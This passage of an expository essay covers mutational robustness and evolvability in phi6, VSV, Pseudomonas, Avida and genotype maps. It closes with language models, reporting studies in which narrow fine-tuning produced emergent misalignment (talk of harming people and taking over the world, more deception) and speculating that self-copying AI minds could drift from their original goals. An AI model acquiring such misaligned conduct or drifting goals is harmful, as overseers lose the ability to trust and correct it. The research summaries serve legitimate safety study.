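Phi6 is a virus that infects the bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae*. In *Evolution of Mutational Robustness in an RNA Virus*, Montville, Froissart and colleagues (2005) studied six phi6 populations that had evolved for 300 generations. In three, nearly every infected cell contained a single virus, while in the other three, most contained two or three. A virus with a defective protein can use a working version made by another virus in the same cell, so co-infection hides harmful mutations. Selection for viruses that tolerate mutations on their own should therefore be weaker where co-infection is common.

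To check this, Montville and colleagues took ten viruses from each of the six populations and started a lineage from each virus. Every day for 20 days, they continued each lineage from a single virus. Selection has almost no effect under these conditions, so nearly any mutation that doesn't kill the virus can persist. A lineage should have acquired about 1.3 harmful mutations on average. Lineages from the three co-infected populations lost more fitness and differed more from one another than lineages from the other three. The viruses from the co-infected populations were therefore "brittle", and those from the other populations were robust.

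In *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* (2008), McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner chose 12 robust and 12 brittle viruses, four from each population, and tested how well their descendants adapted to heat. In the earlier test, lineages from the robust viruses had lost about 11% of their fitness on average, and those from the brittle ones about 32%. This difference is statistically significant in the full set of 60 but not in these 24 alone.

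Five minutes at 45 °C stops about 80% of ordinary phi6 viruses from reproducing. The robust and brittle viruses started out about equally vulnerable to this heat, with average survival of 15% and 13% respectively. Each virus founded a population that went through ten rounds of heat, each followed by five generations of growth at 25 °C. By the end, survival had risen more in the populations founded by robust viruses (P = 0.016).

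The groups had also reproduced about equally well without heat, so a general advantage in reproduction doesn't explain the result. A higher mutation rate in the robust viruses might explain it. McBride and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the two groups produced mutants resistant to a certain chemical, but an earlier comparison had suggested more mutations in the robust viruses, so they did not rule this explanation out. All 12 robust viruses also came from just three populations, which makes the sample effectively smaller than 12, and anything else those populations had in common could have helped them too.

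Goldhill, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Evolvability and robustness in populations of RNA virus Φ6*, repeated the experiment with the six whole populations instead of single viruses. After six days, all three robust populations withstood the heat better than the brittle ones. One mutation with a large effect stabilizes the enzyme the virus uses to break open its host cell, but reduces growth at normal temperatures. By day ten, the mutation had taken over two of the robust populations and was present in about half of the third. It had also taken over one brittle population, but was uncommon in another and absent from the last.

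The three populations that the mutation had taken over survived heat about equally well, whether they were robust or brittle. So robustness seems to have affected how soon a population acquired the mutation, not how well the mutation worked. In the P450 enzymes, by contrast, a mutation that was useful in a stable protein ruined a marginally stable one.

Heat may be an unusually favourable test. McBride and colleagues suspect that the robust viruses have more stable proteins, which could directly help them withstand heat. In preliminary measurements, robust viruses survived better at 42 °C, although a virus's survival at that temperature didn't predict how much its descendants improved at 45 °C. A 2010 review, *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases*, warns against mistaking resistance to one stress for robustness, which should affect performance in many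 environments.

### When stored mutations turn harmful

Sanjuán, Moya and Cuevas (2009), in *A genetic background with low mutational robustness is associated with increased adaptability*, found the opposite with a different challenge. They moved two genetic backgrounds of vesicular stomatitis virus, which also has an RNA genome, into a new type of host cell, and the less robust one adapted better. Both lost similar amounts of fitness in the original host and acquired about the same number of mutations. The researchers argue that robustness helps only where neutral mutations connect large sets of genotypes, which may not be true of RNA viruses in general. Because the study compared only two backgrounds, however, some other difference between them could also explain the result.

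Stern and colleagues proposed an explanation for both findings. When the environment changes, some of the neutral mutations a robust population has accumulated become useful, but others become harmful.

They define robustness as the average fitness of mutants, leaving out beneficial mutations:

r ≈ q + pw,

where q is the share of mutations that are neutral, p is the share that are harmful, and w is the average fitness of the harmful mutants relative to an original fitness of 1. When they grew a vaccine strain of poliovirus, r was 0.37 with little co-infection and 0.49 with a lot of it. Here co-infection makes a population more robust, because the viruses are still sharing cells when their mutations take effect. The phi6 viruses with a history of co-infection were brittle because they had to cope with their mutations alone.

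The poliovirus experiment shows that co-infection reduces the effect of mutations, but the evidence that robustness can be a disadvantage comes from a simulation. Stern and colleagues simulated genomes with 10,000 positions. In the robust population, 80% of mutations were neutral (r = 0.97), and in the brittle one, 20% were (r = 0.90). The environment then changed, making mutations at some randomly chosen positions harmful and at others beneficial, each altering fitness by 10%. Population size also fell to 100, as may happen when a virus infects a new host.

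This can hurt a robust population more than a brittle one, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose mutations at 100 positions become harmful, and each now lowers fitness by 10%. Before the change, about 80 of those positions were neutral in the robust population and about 20 in the brittle one. If half the members carry the mutation at each formerly neutral position, average fitness falls to 0.95⁸⁰, or about 2% of its earlier level, in the robust population, and to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, in the brittle one. Mutations that become beneficial offset some of this loss, and the robust population has more of those too.

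Stern and colleagues simulated 400 combinations, with between 50 and 1,000 positions becoming harmful and between 50 and 1,000 becoming beneficial. Over the first ten generations, the robust population was fitter in much of this range, but the brittle one was fitter when harmful changes greatly outnumbered beneficial ones. Such an imbalance may be common in nature. In published measurements on two viruses moved to new hosts, most mutations reduced fitness. From these data, they estimated that a brittle population would do better in all but one of the new hosts.

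The disadvantage is temporary, because selection removes the harmful mutations within a few rounds of replication. But a new infection may fail during those first generations. In the simulations, robustness had a larger effect when a population spent 100 generations in one environment before the change than when it spent 20, because more mutations had accumulated.

These results depend on how similar the two environments are. In the simulation, a mutation's effect in the old environment does not predict its effect in the new one. In an earlier model, Masel assumed that the effects were correlated and found that hidden variation helped populations adapt. The simulation also lets each position evolve independently, whereas real viruses inherit harmful and beneficial mutations together unless recombination separates them.

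### Programs that copy themselves

A digital organism is a short computer program that copies itself and sometimes makes mistakes. In the software platform Avida, each program is a list of 100 instructions drawn from a set of 26. The program copies the list one instruction at a time and then splits off the copy, which replaces a randomly chosen program in the population. Programs compete for processor time. If a mutation enables a program to perform a logical operation such as AND or OR, that program receives more processor time and can copy itself faster. The researcher decides which operations earn extra processor time but doesn't directly set the speed of copying.

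Elena and Sanjuán (2008), in *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, evolved 180 populations at various sizes and mutation rates in an environment that rewarded four operations. In 62 of them, the most common program could perform all four. They tested all 2,500 possible single mutations in each of these programs and measured robustness by the average effect on fitness, leaving out beneficial mutations. In the most fragile program, 10% of mutations were neutral and 0.5% were beneficial, compared with 40% and 3.3% in the most robust program, which had similar fitness.

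They then put both programs in a new environment that rewarded four more operations, with 50 populations of 10,000 for each program. At an average of 0.3 mutations per copy, the fragile program's descendants were ahead for roughly the first 50 generations, and then the robust program's descendants overtook them. At 0.03 mutations per copy, this took about 650 generations.

Results were less clear in a more complex environment that rewarded 77 operations. The fragile program's descendants were ahead after about 100 generations at every mutation rate. After 5,000 generations, the robust program's descendants had overtaken them, but only at mutation rates above 0.3 per copy.

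Elena and Sanjuán also started one population from each of the 62 programs. In the simple environment, the correlation between robustness and long-term improvement was positive at all three mutation rates they tried, but settled at only 0.10 to 0.17. A correlation that weak among 62 programs could easily arise by chance. In the complex environment, the correlation was negative throughout at the lowest and highest mutation rates. At the middle rate, it became positive for a while, then fell towards zero. The evidence for a long-term benefit therefore comes mostly from the simple environment and two extreme programs.

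The robust program's slow start is surprising, since more of its mutations were beneficial. Elena and Sanjuán suggest that harmful mutations slowed its adaptation. The programs reproduce without recombination, so a beneficial mutation spreads only with the rest of the program it arose in. Mutations do less damage to robust programs, so selection removes harmful ones more slowly, and a beneficial mutation is more likely to arise in a program that already carries harmful ones. In the 2010 model by Draghi and colleagues, robustness instead slows adaptation by reducing the number of mutations that change the phenotype.

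### Why populations become robust

In Elena and Sanjuán's first experiment, high mutation rates produced more robust programs, although the environment didn't reward robustness. In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (1999), van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen had already explained how this can happen. In their model, all genotypes on a neutral network reproduce equally fast, and those outside it reproduce much more slowly. The population still doesn't spread evenly over the network, because a genotype with many neutral neighbours loses fewer offspring to harmful mutations and gains more members through mutations from its neighbours.

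Suppose that of the sixteen four-digit strings, only 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000 can reproduce. The string 0000 has four neutral neighbours, while each of the others has only one, 0000 itself. Let Pₛ be the share of the population with genotype s, and let d be the average number of neutral neighbours per member. When the population has settled,

d × Pₛ = the sum of Pₜ over all neutral neighbours t of s.

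In the solution, one third of the population has the string 0000 and one sixth has each of the other four, so d = 2. If the population were spread evenly over the five strings, the average would be 1.6. Average robustness is therefore 50% instead of 40%, although no string copies itself faster than another.

The average depends only on which genotypes are neighbours. It is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. Changing the mutation rate or the advantage of being on the network does not change the average, provided that many mutants arise in each generation.

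Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested this on a network of 51,028 RNA sequences, each 18 nucleotides long, that fold into the same shape. Each sequence has 54 neighbours, of which 12.0 are neutral on average. The theory predicts that this average rises to 15.7 in an evolving population. Simulated populations of 10,000 converged on 15.7, whether they started from a sequence with 5 neutral neighbours or one with 24. Evolution made the population 31% more robust than one spread evenly across the network. *The Effect of Recombination on the Neutral Evolution of Genetic Robustness* (2008) found that recombination also concentrates populations in the highly neutral regions of random networks.

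Programs can also become more robust by changing how their parts depend on one another. In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami followed programs as they adapted to a high mutation rate. In many cases the share of neutral mutations rose to as much as 30%. The effects of different mutations also became more independent, which the researchers interpret as a sign that links between vital sections of the code had been broken.

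### Slower but more robust

Robustness costs nothing in the model by van Nimwegen and colleagues, but at a high enough mutation rate selection can favour it even when it makes copying slower. Suppose a program makes c copies in a given time, each copy has a probability μ of carrying one mutation, and a share q of mutations are neutral while the rest are fatal. The number of working copies is then

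c(1 − μ(1 − q)).

The table compares a fast, fragile program (c = 12, q = 0.1) with a slower, robust one (c = 10, q = 0.4).

| Share of copies with a mutation | Working copies, fast program | Working copies, robust program |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| 40% | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 5.2 |

The robust program gains the advantage when the mutation rate exceeds about 42%.

In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), Wilke, Wang and colleagues studied self-copying computer programs. They derived 40 pairs of populations from 40 different ancestors and gave one population in each pair four times the mutation rate of the other. At high mutation rates, programs that copied themselves more slowly could displace faster ones if the average mutation did them less harm. The researchers called this "survival of the flattest". Caltech's announcement represented fitness as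 height, with the faster programs on a high, narrow peak and the slower ones on a lower, broader one.

Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, confirmed the effect in two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, one of which replicated faster than the other. Among Elena and Sanjuán's 62 programs, the more robust ones tended to be slightly less fit (correlation −0.27). When mutations are frequent, selection can favour robustness itself, even if the more robust variants perform less well. *Adaptation of turnip mosaic potyvirus to a specific niche* reports that selection for performance can also reduce robustness in a plant virus.

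Selection for robustness can even suppress a phenotype that performs as well as its rivals. *Phenotype selection due to mutational robustness* (Kikuchi, 2024) simulated networks of 40 genes with 120 links between them. A network was fit if a signal greatly increased its output. Some networks returned to low output when the signal disappeared, while others stayed on and were called one-way switches. One-way switches were the most common type among randomly sampled networks of high fitness, but evolution strongly suppressed them. They tended to be fragile, and in the most extreme case, cutting any one of 109 links would have ruined the network.

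AI minds that copied themselves exactly would not face this pressure. But if they made frequent errors when copying or revising themselves, the minds that errors damaged least could leave the most working successors, even if other minds were better at their tasks. Goals could be selected in the same way. If two goals served survival equally well, the one that fewer errors changed would tend to become more common, whether or not it was the civilization's original goal.

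## Fixed cores with changeable parts

A robust trait persists despite mutations, wherever they fall. Organisms also combine stability with change by keeping some parts nearly constant while others vary freely. The constant parts need not tolerate mutations at all, as long as useful change can happen elsewhere.

### Old machinery, new instructions

Animals differ enormously in form, but their cells work in much the same way. Kirschner and Gerhart (1998), in *Evolvability*, argued that this similarity helps explain the variety in form. They called the shared machinery conserved core processes. *The Transformation Experiment of Frederick Griffith II*, a review that draws on their theory, includes among these processes secretion, signalling, metabolism, and the building of membranes and the cell's internal skeleton. On this account, animals diversified mainly through changes in the regulation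 of these processes, which determines when, where and under what conditions a cell uses them.

Regulation is easy to change because the signal that starts a process carries hardly any information about how to carry it out, a property Kirschner and Gerhart call weak linkage. A new signal can therefore start an old process without any change in the machinery. Many signals also depend on very short stretches of DNA where regulatory proteins bind, and Harvard Magazine's *Better Living through Evolution* (2005) notes that such stretches can arise easily.

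A rough calculation shows how readily mutation can create new binding sites. Suppose a protein binds to one particular sequence of eight nucleotides. Of the 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences of that length, 24 differ from it at a single position. A random stretch of eight nucleotides therefore has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being one mutation away from a binding site, and a region of 3,000 nucleotides beside a gene would contain about one such stretch.

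The growth of a limb illustrates another property on Kirschner and Gerhart's list, exploratory behaviour. A longer leg needs longer bones, and muscles, nerves and blood vessels to match. In the embryo, muscle cells migrate into the growing limb, nerve fibres grow out in excess and die back where they find nothing to connect to, and blood vessels grow towards tissue that is short of oxygen. These tissues adjust to whatever bones are there, so a mutation that affects only the bones can produce a working leg. If the genome instead specified the position of each nerve and vessel, a mutation that lengthened the bones would be useless without several others.

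*Evolution of Social Insect Polyphenism Facilitated by the Sex Differentiation Cascade* mentions an extreme case, the "two-legged goat effect", in which an animal's body adapts during development to walking on two legs, even though its ancestors were never selected for this. The goat's offspring would not inherit the change, so the example shows only how much the core processes can adjust to.

Gerhart and Kirschner (2007), in *The Theory of Facilitated Variation*, claim that this design reduces the number of regulatory changes needed to produce a viable new form, makes fewer mutations lethal, and lets a population retain more genetic variation. The last two benefits also follow from robustness.

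Draghi and Wagner (2009) report many objections to the claim that natural selection can increase evolvability. (This is Günter Wagner, not the Andreas Wagner who studied RNA shapes.) A mutation spreads when it helps its carriers now, so it seems that selection could not favour a design for its benefits in an unknown future. Draghi and Wagner (2008) had already replied that this is an empirical question about how well past environments predict future ones, not a logical paradox. If the same challenges keep returning, lineages that meet them easily will outlast the others.

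Core processes are conserved whatever the reason, so the objection does not affect that observation. They may be conserved simply because so much depends on them that nearly any change is fatal. Their usefulness for later evolution would then be a by-product. Kirschner and Gerhart also took their evidence from animals, and biologists have studied the development of only a few animal species in detail. Andreas Wagner (2022) wrote that there was still little experimental evidence on whether natural selection had acted on evolvability.

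### Bacteria that had to keep switching

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey studied *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can live in two states, one that overproduces cellulose and one that doesn't make it. In an unshaken tube, cells that overproduce cellulose form a mat at the surface. The mat favours mutants that live in it without making cellulose. These non-producers use up the oxygen in the liquid, which favours mutants that make cellulose and colonize the surface.

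The researchers forced lineages to switch repeatedly between the two states. They started a tube with a single producer, waited six days, spread a sample on agar and looked for colonies of non-producers. They used one of these colonies to start the next tube, in which they looked for producers after three days. Because every tube started from one colony, the other state had to arise by mutation each time.

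There were four groups of eight lineages. When a lineage failed to produce the required state, it went extinct and a randomly chosen surviving lineage from the same group replaced it. Selection thus favoured both fast-growing cells within each tube and lineages whose descendants could reliably switch.

One group died out at the 48th switch. In two others, the successful lineages had lost a gene for DNA repair, which raised their genome-wide mutation rates 300-fold and 350-fold. The remaining group survived all 80 switches with its overall mutation rate unchanged.

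Barnett and colleagues sequenced hundreds of bacteria from this last group and put 548 mutations in order. The mutations affected 84 genes, but one regulatory gene, *pflu0185*, accounted for 306 of the 520 switches between states. Its protein breaks down a signalling molecule that turns on cellulose production, so cells make cellulose when the protein is broken but not when it works.

In 186 of those 306 switches, the mutation added or removed copies of a seven-nucleotide sequence near the start of the gene. Cells read a gene three nucleotides at a time, so one extra copy shifts how the cell groups all the nucleotides after it and disables the protein. Removing the extra copy repairs the gene, and so does adding two more, because three extra copies make 21 nucleotides, a multiple of three.

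Repeated sequences are also prone to this kind of mutation. The two strands of DNA sometimes separate and rejoin one repeat out of place, which adds or deletes a copy. This happens more often when there are more repeats. With one extra copy, the gene mutated this way about 450 times as often as in the ancestor, and with five extra copies, more than 10,000 times as often. Cells that had just gained the first extra copy were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as cells that had switched by any other mutation. Once changes in the repeat became common, the extinction rate fell from 26% to 10% per switch.

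Before the repeat took over, 24 mutations had accumulated in the gene or just upstream of it, and each had benefited the cells immediately by causing a switch they needed. Some of them weakened the protein or reduced its production. Others then restored the non-producing state by making cells transcribe the gene more often, until they transcribed it 30 times as often as the ancestor had. Frequent transcription in turn makes the repeat more likely to slip. The immediate benefits contradict the usual assumption of sceptics, noted by Barnett and colleagues, that mutations that improve evolvability are at first useless or even harmful, so that chance or selection would eliminate them.

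The experiment also fits the idea of a fixed core with a changeable regulator. A lineage could stop making cellulose by adjusting the regulator or by breaking the machinery that makes it. Both worked equally well at first, but broken machinery is hard to repair, and most of the remaining extinctions followed from mutations that broke it.

The repeat did not grow much at first, because the large populations produced enough mutants anyway. Barnett and colleagues therefore started 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy, cut the population by a factor of 30 and allowed only 24 hours per switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed to make the second. The lineages that gained copies survived. After ten switches, the survivors had an average of eight extra copies, and some had as many as 16.

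These results show bacteria quickly returning to two states that their ancestors had already been in, which is a smaller achievement than finding a new one. But there are signs that fast switching has a wider benefit. When non-producers arose through a change in the repeat, 21% of them (19 of 91) carried an additional mutation elsewhere, compared with 6% (10 of 167) of those that arose in other ways. Fast switching may leave more time for such mutations to spread. The researchers tested a sample of these mutations and found that some were beneficial, including a pair that increased the fitness of producers by about 40%.

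Only one group in four evolved the repeat, and Barnett and colleagues call their regime "contrived" because failed lineages are rarely replaced so strictly in nature. They expect similar conditions in disease-causing bacteria, which must repeatedly change their surface to escape a host's immune system. Many such bacteria do have hypermutable repeats in the genes involved. The two groups with defective DNA repair had also evolved a way to switch, but it gave them a much higher mutation rate in every gene, including those that needed to stay the same.

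### Freezing a stop sign

An extra repeat in *pflu0185* changes how the cell reads everything after it. One short element has a similar effect in the Fibonacci map, an abstract model from *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts* (Greenbury and Ahnert, 2015). The genotypes are strings of 0s and 1s, read from the left, and the first "11" acts as a stop signal. The digits up to and including it determine the phenotype, and the digits after it have no effect, so they can mutate freely.

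A version with a three-letter alphabet is easier to work through. Srivastava and colleagues used strings of twelve letters, each 0, 1 or 2. The first 2 is the stop sign, and the letters before it are the phenotype. Strings without a 2 have no valid phenotype. Strings of six letters are enough to show how the map works.

Take the phenotype 01. Its genotypes begin with 012, and the last three letters can be anything, which gives 27 genotypes. Single mutations can lead to new phenotypes in three places:

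- Swapping 0 and 1 in one of the first two letters gives 11 or 00.
- Changing one of the first two letters to 2 moves the stop sign forward and shortens the phenotype, either to 0 or to nothing at all.
- Changing the stop sign to 0 or 1 makes the phenotype run on to the next 2. Depending on the letters that follow, the result is one of 2 phenotypes with three letters, 4 with four letters or 8 with five.

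That makes 2 + 2 + 14 = 18 new phenotypes, of which 14 depend on mutating the stop sign. The last three letters vary without effect while the sign is in place, but they become part of the phenotype once it mutates, so different genotypes in the network then produce different new phenotypes.

In the low-evolvability variant, the first stop sign cannot mutate. Srivastava and colleagues also exclude mutations that would put a new stop sign in front of it, because the new one would then be first and could not mutate back. Only the two swaps remain, so the evolvability of 01 drops from 18 to 2. The number of genotypes stays the same.

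| Phenotype | Genotypes | New phenotypes, ordinary map | New phenotypes, stop sign frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 32 | 1 |
| 01 | 27 | 18 | 2 |
| 011 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| 0110 | 3 | 10 | 4 |

In the ordinary map, phenotypes with more genotypes border on more new phenotypes. If the stop sign can't mutate, they border on fewer, which gives a negative relationship between robustness and evolvability like the one theorists found between different traits. In Greenbury and Ahnert's formula for the ordinary map, mutations in the letters before the stop sign would by themselves make the correlation negative, but mutations of the stop sign make it positive.

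The difference is even larger over many mutations. With six letters there are 63 phenotypes, and a lineage in the ordinary map can eventually reach all of them. With the stop sign frozen, a lineage that starts at 01 can only become 00, 10 or 11. Its last three letters can keep mutating, but those mutations never affect the phenotype.

Freezing a different letter would rule out far fewer phenotypes. If the first letter of 01 could not change, 16 of the 18 neighbouring phenotypes would remain, and in the long run the lineage could reach all 31 phenotypes that begin with 0, including its own. If the first letter stood for a goal, a lineage could keep that goal and still take many forms. Freezing an element that controls how the other parts are used rules out many more forms, even if that element looks just as small.

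Real genomes have no such sharp boundary between the parts that matter and those that don't. Greenbury and Ahnert acknowledge that some DNA outside genes still has effects and that many mutations within genes have none. They compare the two parts of their strings to the stems and loops of RNA. Mutations in a loop are much more likely than mutations in a stem to leave the RNA's shape unchanged.

### Sites that serve two traits

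Freezing a part costs more when other traits depend on it. The cost of such pleiotropy is easy to count in a simple case.

Suppose a mind's method depends on six sites in its genotype, each either 0 or 1, and every combination gives a different method, for a total of 2⁶ = 64. If other sites determine the goal, freezing those sites leaves all 64 methods available. If two of the six sites also determine the goal, freezing them leaves four sites free, and 2⁴ = 16 methods. In general, if a method depends on n sites and s of them also determine the goal, freezing the goal leaves 2ⁿ⁻ˢ methods. An AI mind that stored its values separately would be like the first case, as long as its methods did not depend on those values.

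Each shared site halves the number of methods, so two shared sites leave a quarter of them whether n is 6 or 600, although a quarter of 2⁶⁰⁰ is still an enormous number. The loss matters less when more of the methods would work. If only one of the 64 works, and it is equally likely to be any of them, the chance that it is among the remaining 16 is 25%. If ten work, scattered at random, the chance that at least one remains is about 96%.

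Freezing the shared sites may also be stricter than necessary, because the aim is to keep the goal. Suppose the goal persists as long as at least one of the two shared sites is 1. Three of their four combinations preserve it, which leaves 3 × 16 = 48 methods, and a lineage can reach all of them one mutation at a time without losing the goal. If the goal persists only when the two sites match, 2 × 16 = 32 methods preserve it, but they form two groups of 16, and moving between the groups without losing the goal takes two simultaneous mutations.

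Pleiotropy can also help evolution. Mehra and Hintze (2024), in *The Role of Pleiotropy and Epistasis on Evolvability and Robustness*, note that genes with several effects make it harder for selection to improve each trait independently, but can produce new combinations of traits. Their earlier simulations favoured separating the effects of genes when mutations are frequent. Populations that reduced both pleiotropy and the interactions between genes could maintain high fitness where one would otherwise expect slower but more robust competitors to win.

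The number of remaining methods also doesn't show how hard it is to find a good one. Chaturvedi (2026), in *Architecture-dependent Effects of Trade-offs on Evolutionary Navigability and Epistasis*, modelled genotypes whose effects pass through several layers before they reach the phenotype. Each element takes its input from three elements in the layer below, so one site can influence many traits. Fitness depended on two groups of traits, which tended to conflict in some runs. In genotype-phenotype maps with many sites and few layers, the conflict made it more likely that a path of steadily rising fitness led from a poor genotype to a good one. In the other maps, it made little difference. But both groups of traits could change in this model, so a lineage could give up some of one for more of the other, which isn't possible for a lineage that must keep its goal exactly as it is.

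## Today's AI models: whether goals stay put when skills are trained

Researchers can already test whether a language model's goals and skills depend on the same parts of the model. Training adjusts the model's billions of weights step by step to reduce its errors on a large body of text. Fine-tuning is further, shorter training on narrower examples, usually to teach a task or a style of answering.

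Goals are harder to observe than skills. A researcher can grade a model's answers to mathematics problems, but has to infer its goals from what it writes or does. The experiments therefore measure behavior, and in a few of them researchers also ask the model what its goal is.

### Many weight settings, one behaviour

Some changes to a network's weights don't affect its output. The units in a layer can trade places, as long as their connections move with them. A layer of ten units has 10! = 3,628,800 orders, all of which compute the same thing. Other neutral changes are gradual. Suppose a signal x passes through two weights in a row, a and b, so that the output is abx. The output is 6x with a = 2 and b = 3, and also with a = 4 and b = 1.5. The network can move gradually from one setting to the other without changing the output by keeping ab = 6. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging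 to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists several exact symmetries of both kinds in transformers, the design behind most language models.

These symmetries probably add little to evolvability. Reordering the units gives a network whose neighbours behave as the old neighbours did, much as identical spare proteins give mutations nothing new to act on. In the example with two weights, adding 0.1 to b raises the output by 0.2x at the first setting and 0.4x at the second. At both settings, though, small mutations only move the output slightly above or below 6x.

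Networks trained separately from different random starting points differ in more than the order of their units, but a continuous path of settings with low loss (the error that training reduces) can still link two of them. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) traces this discovery to two papers from 2018. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) linked two small networks that had learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 97, and accuracy stayed above 99.85% along the whole path. The paper conjectures that all the good settings for this task form one connected region. A few successful paths can support this conjecture but not prove it. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends the finding from image classifiers to models that generate data.

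Li and Shen looked for straight paths, which are harder to find. Averaging the weights of two separately trained models usually gives a bad model, partly because corresponding units are in different places. When Li and Shen first used the symmetries to align the models, the loss barely rose along the straight line between two language models with 160 million weights each, but rose slightly for models with billions of weights.

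A connected low-loss region is the closest thing in these models to a neutral network. But loss measures performance only on particular data, so two models in the same region may perform similarly on that data yet behave differently on other data and have different goals.

### Random changes and directed ones

Gan and Isola (2026) came close to a mutation experiment in *Neural Thickets*. They added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and made 1,000 variants of each. They then estimated

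δ(m) = the probability that a variant scores at least m points higher than the original.

This probability rose with the size of the model, and the improvements became more varied and specialized. In a test of 500 variants on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry, variants that did best on one task tended to do worse on others, especially in larger models. Having the 50 best variants vote on each answer mostly matched or beat standard ways of training a finished model, although part of the gain came from better formatting of the answers.

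The variety seems to come from earlier training. When Gan and Isola trained a tiny network to continue several kinds of curve, random changes to its weights produced many different continuations. When they trained on straight lines alone, almost all the continuations were alike. The study measured only skills, so it doesn't show how often a random change that improves a skill also alters a model's conduct.

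Ordinary training, however, differs from evolution across a neutral network because it doesn't rely on random changes. A training program calculates the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and then adjusts all the weights at once to lower it. The model doesn't have to drift through neutral changes until a useful one comes within reach. The gradient also reflects only what the loss measures. If a weight affects both a skill and a goal, and the loss measures only the skill, training will change that weight regardless of what happens to the goal.

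Some methods do use random changes, and *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applied one of them to models with billions of weights. But this kind of training can improve a model even when selecting among the variants would fail. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles. In each round they tested 30 random variants and moved the model by a weighted average of the 30 changes, counting a change positively if its variant scored above the group's average and negatively otherwise. At first, many variants beat the model they were made from. Later almost none did, but the model kept improving.

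An example with a single weight shows how this can happen. Suppose changing the weight by x changes the score by 0.1x − x². Changes of +1 and −1 then alter the score by −0.9 and −1.1, so both variants are worse than the original, and natural selection among these three could only keep the original. But the +1 change lowers the score less, which indicates that the weight should go up. A small step of 0.05 in that direction raises the score by 0.005 − 0.0025 = 0.0025.

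### Narrow training, broad changes

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that the model then wrote about harming people and taking over the world when asked questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

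Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained one version of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code. Both versions completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about being betrayed by a trusted person, and another model scored the completions. Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, scored significantly worse after training on insecure code in both training runs. Three others did in one run. The scores measure what the models wrote, which may or may not reflect a goal.

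Eight newer and older open models went through a broader test in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, where Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each one on 13 datasets, including insecure code and incorrect financial advice. They measured eight kinds of misconduct and left out test items on the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of misconduct before training and r′ the rate after it, the shift is

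(r′ − r)/(1 − r).

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is a shift of 0.5. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in general ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
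| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

In most of these models, conduct changed a lot while general ability barely changed. The results are least certain for the models whose conduct changed most and least. Part of Ministral's shift may come from its loss of ability. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method adjusted its attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers, which may be why its conduct didn't change. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

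Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67), whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. But the largest model in the table has 70 billion weights, and the consistent cases after training on insecure code were all models with more than 200 billion, so Domingues and colleagues could not have detected a threshold that high.

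The control models are at least as important for a civilization that wants new skills. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second version of each model on the same prompts with good answers. Its conduct barely changed, whereas misconduct in the examples had spread to other subjects. Training on harmless examples may still not be entirely safe, since Schreiber and Goldstein saw some decline in conduct after training on secure code too.

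Misconduct seems to spread because one internal change can affect a model's conduct on many subjects, a form of pleiotropy. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' activations, the internal signals that a prompt produces, before and after narrow training. Activations for the training prompts and for unrelated test prompts had shifted in overlapping directions.

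Safe conduct and usefulness are also hard to separate in a model's weights. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion weights. They identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights. They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful answers, and removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay along those directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy in mathematics, and removing the safety directions worked no better than removing random ones. This is evidence against there being a small set of goal weights that one could freeze. The method can detect only separation along straight directions, so a more complicated kind remains possible.

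### Learning the skill without the side effect

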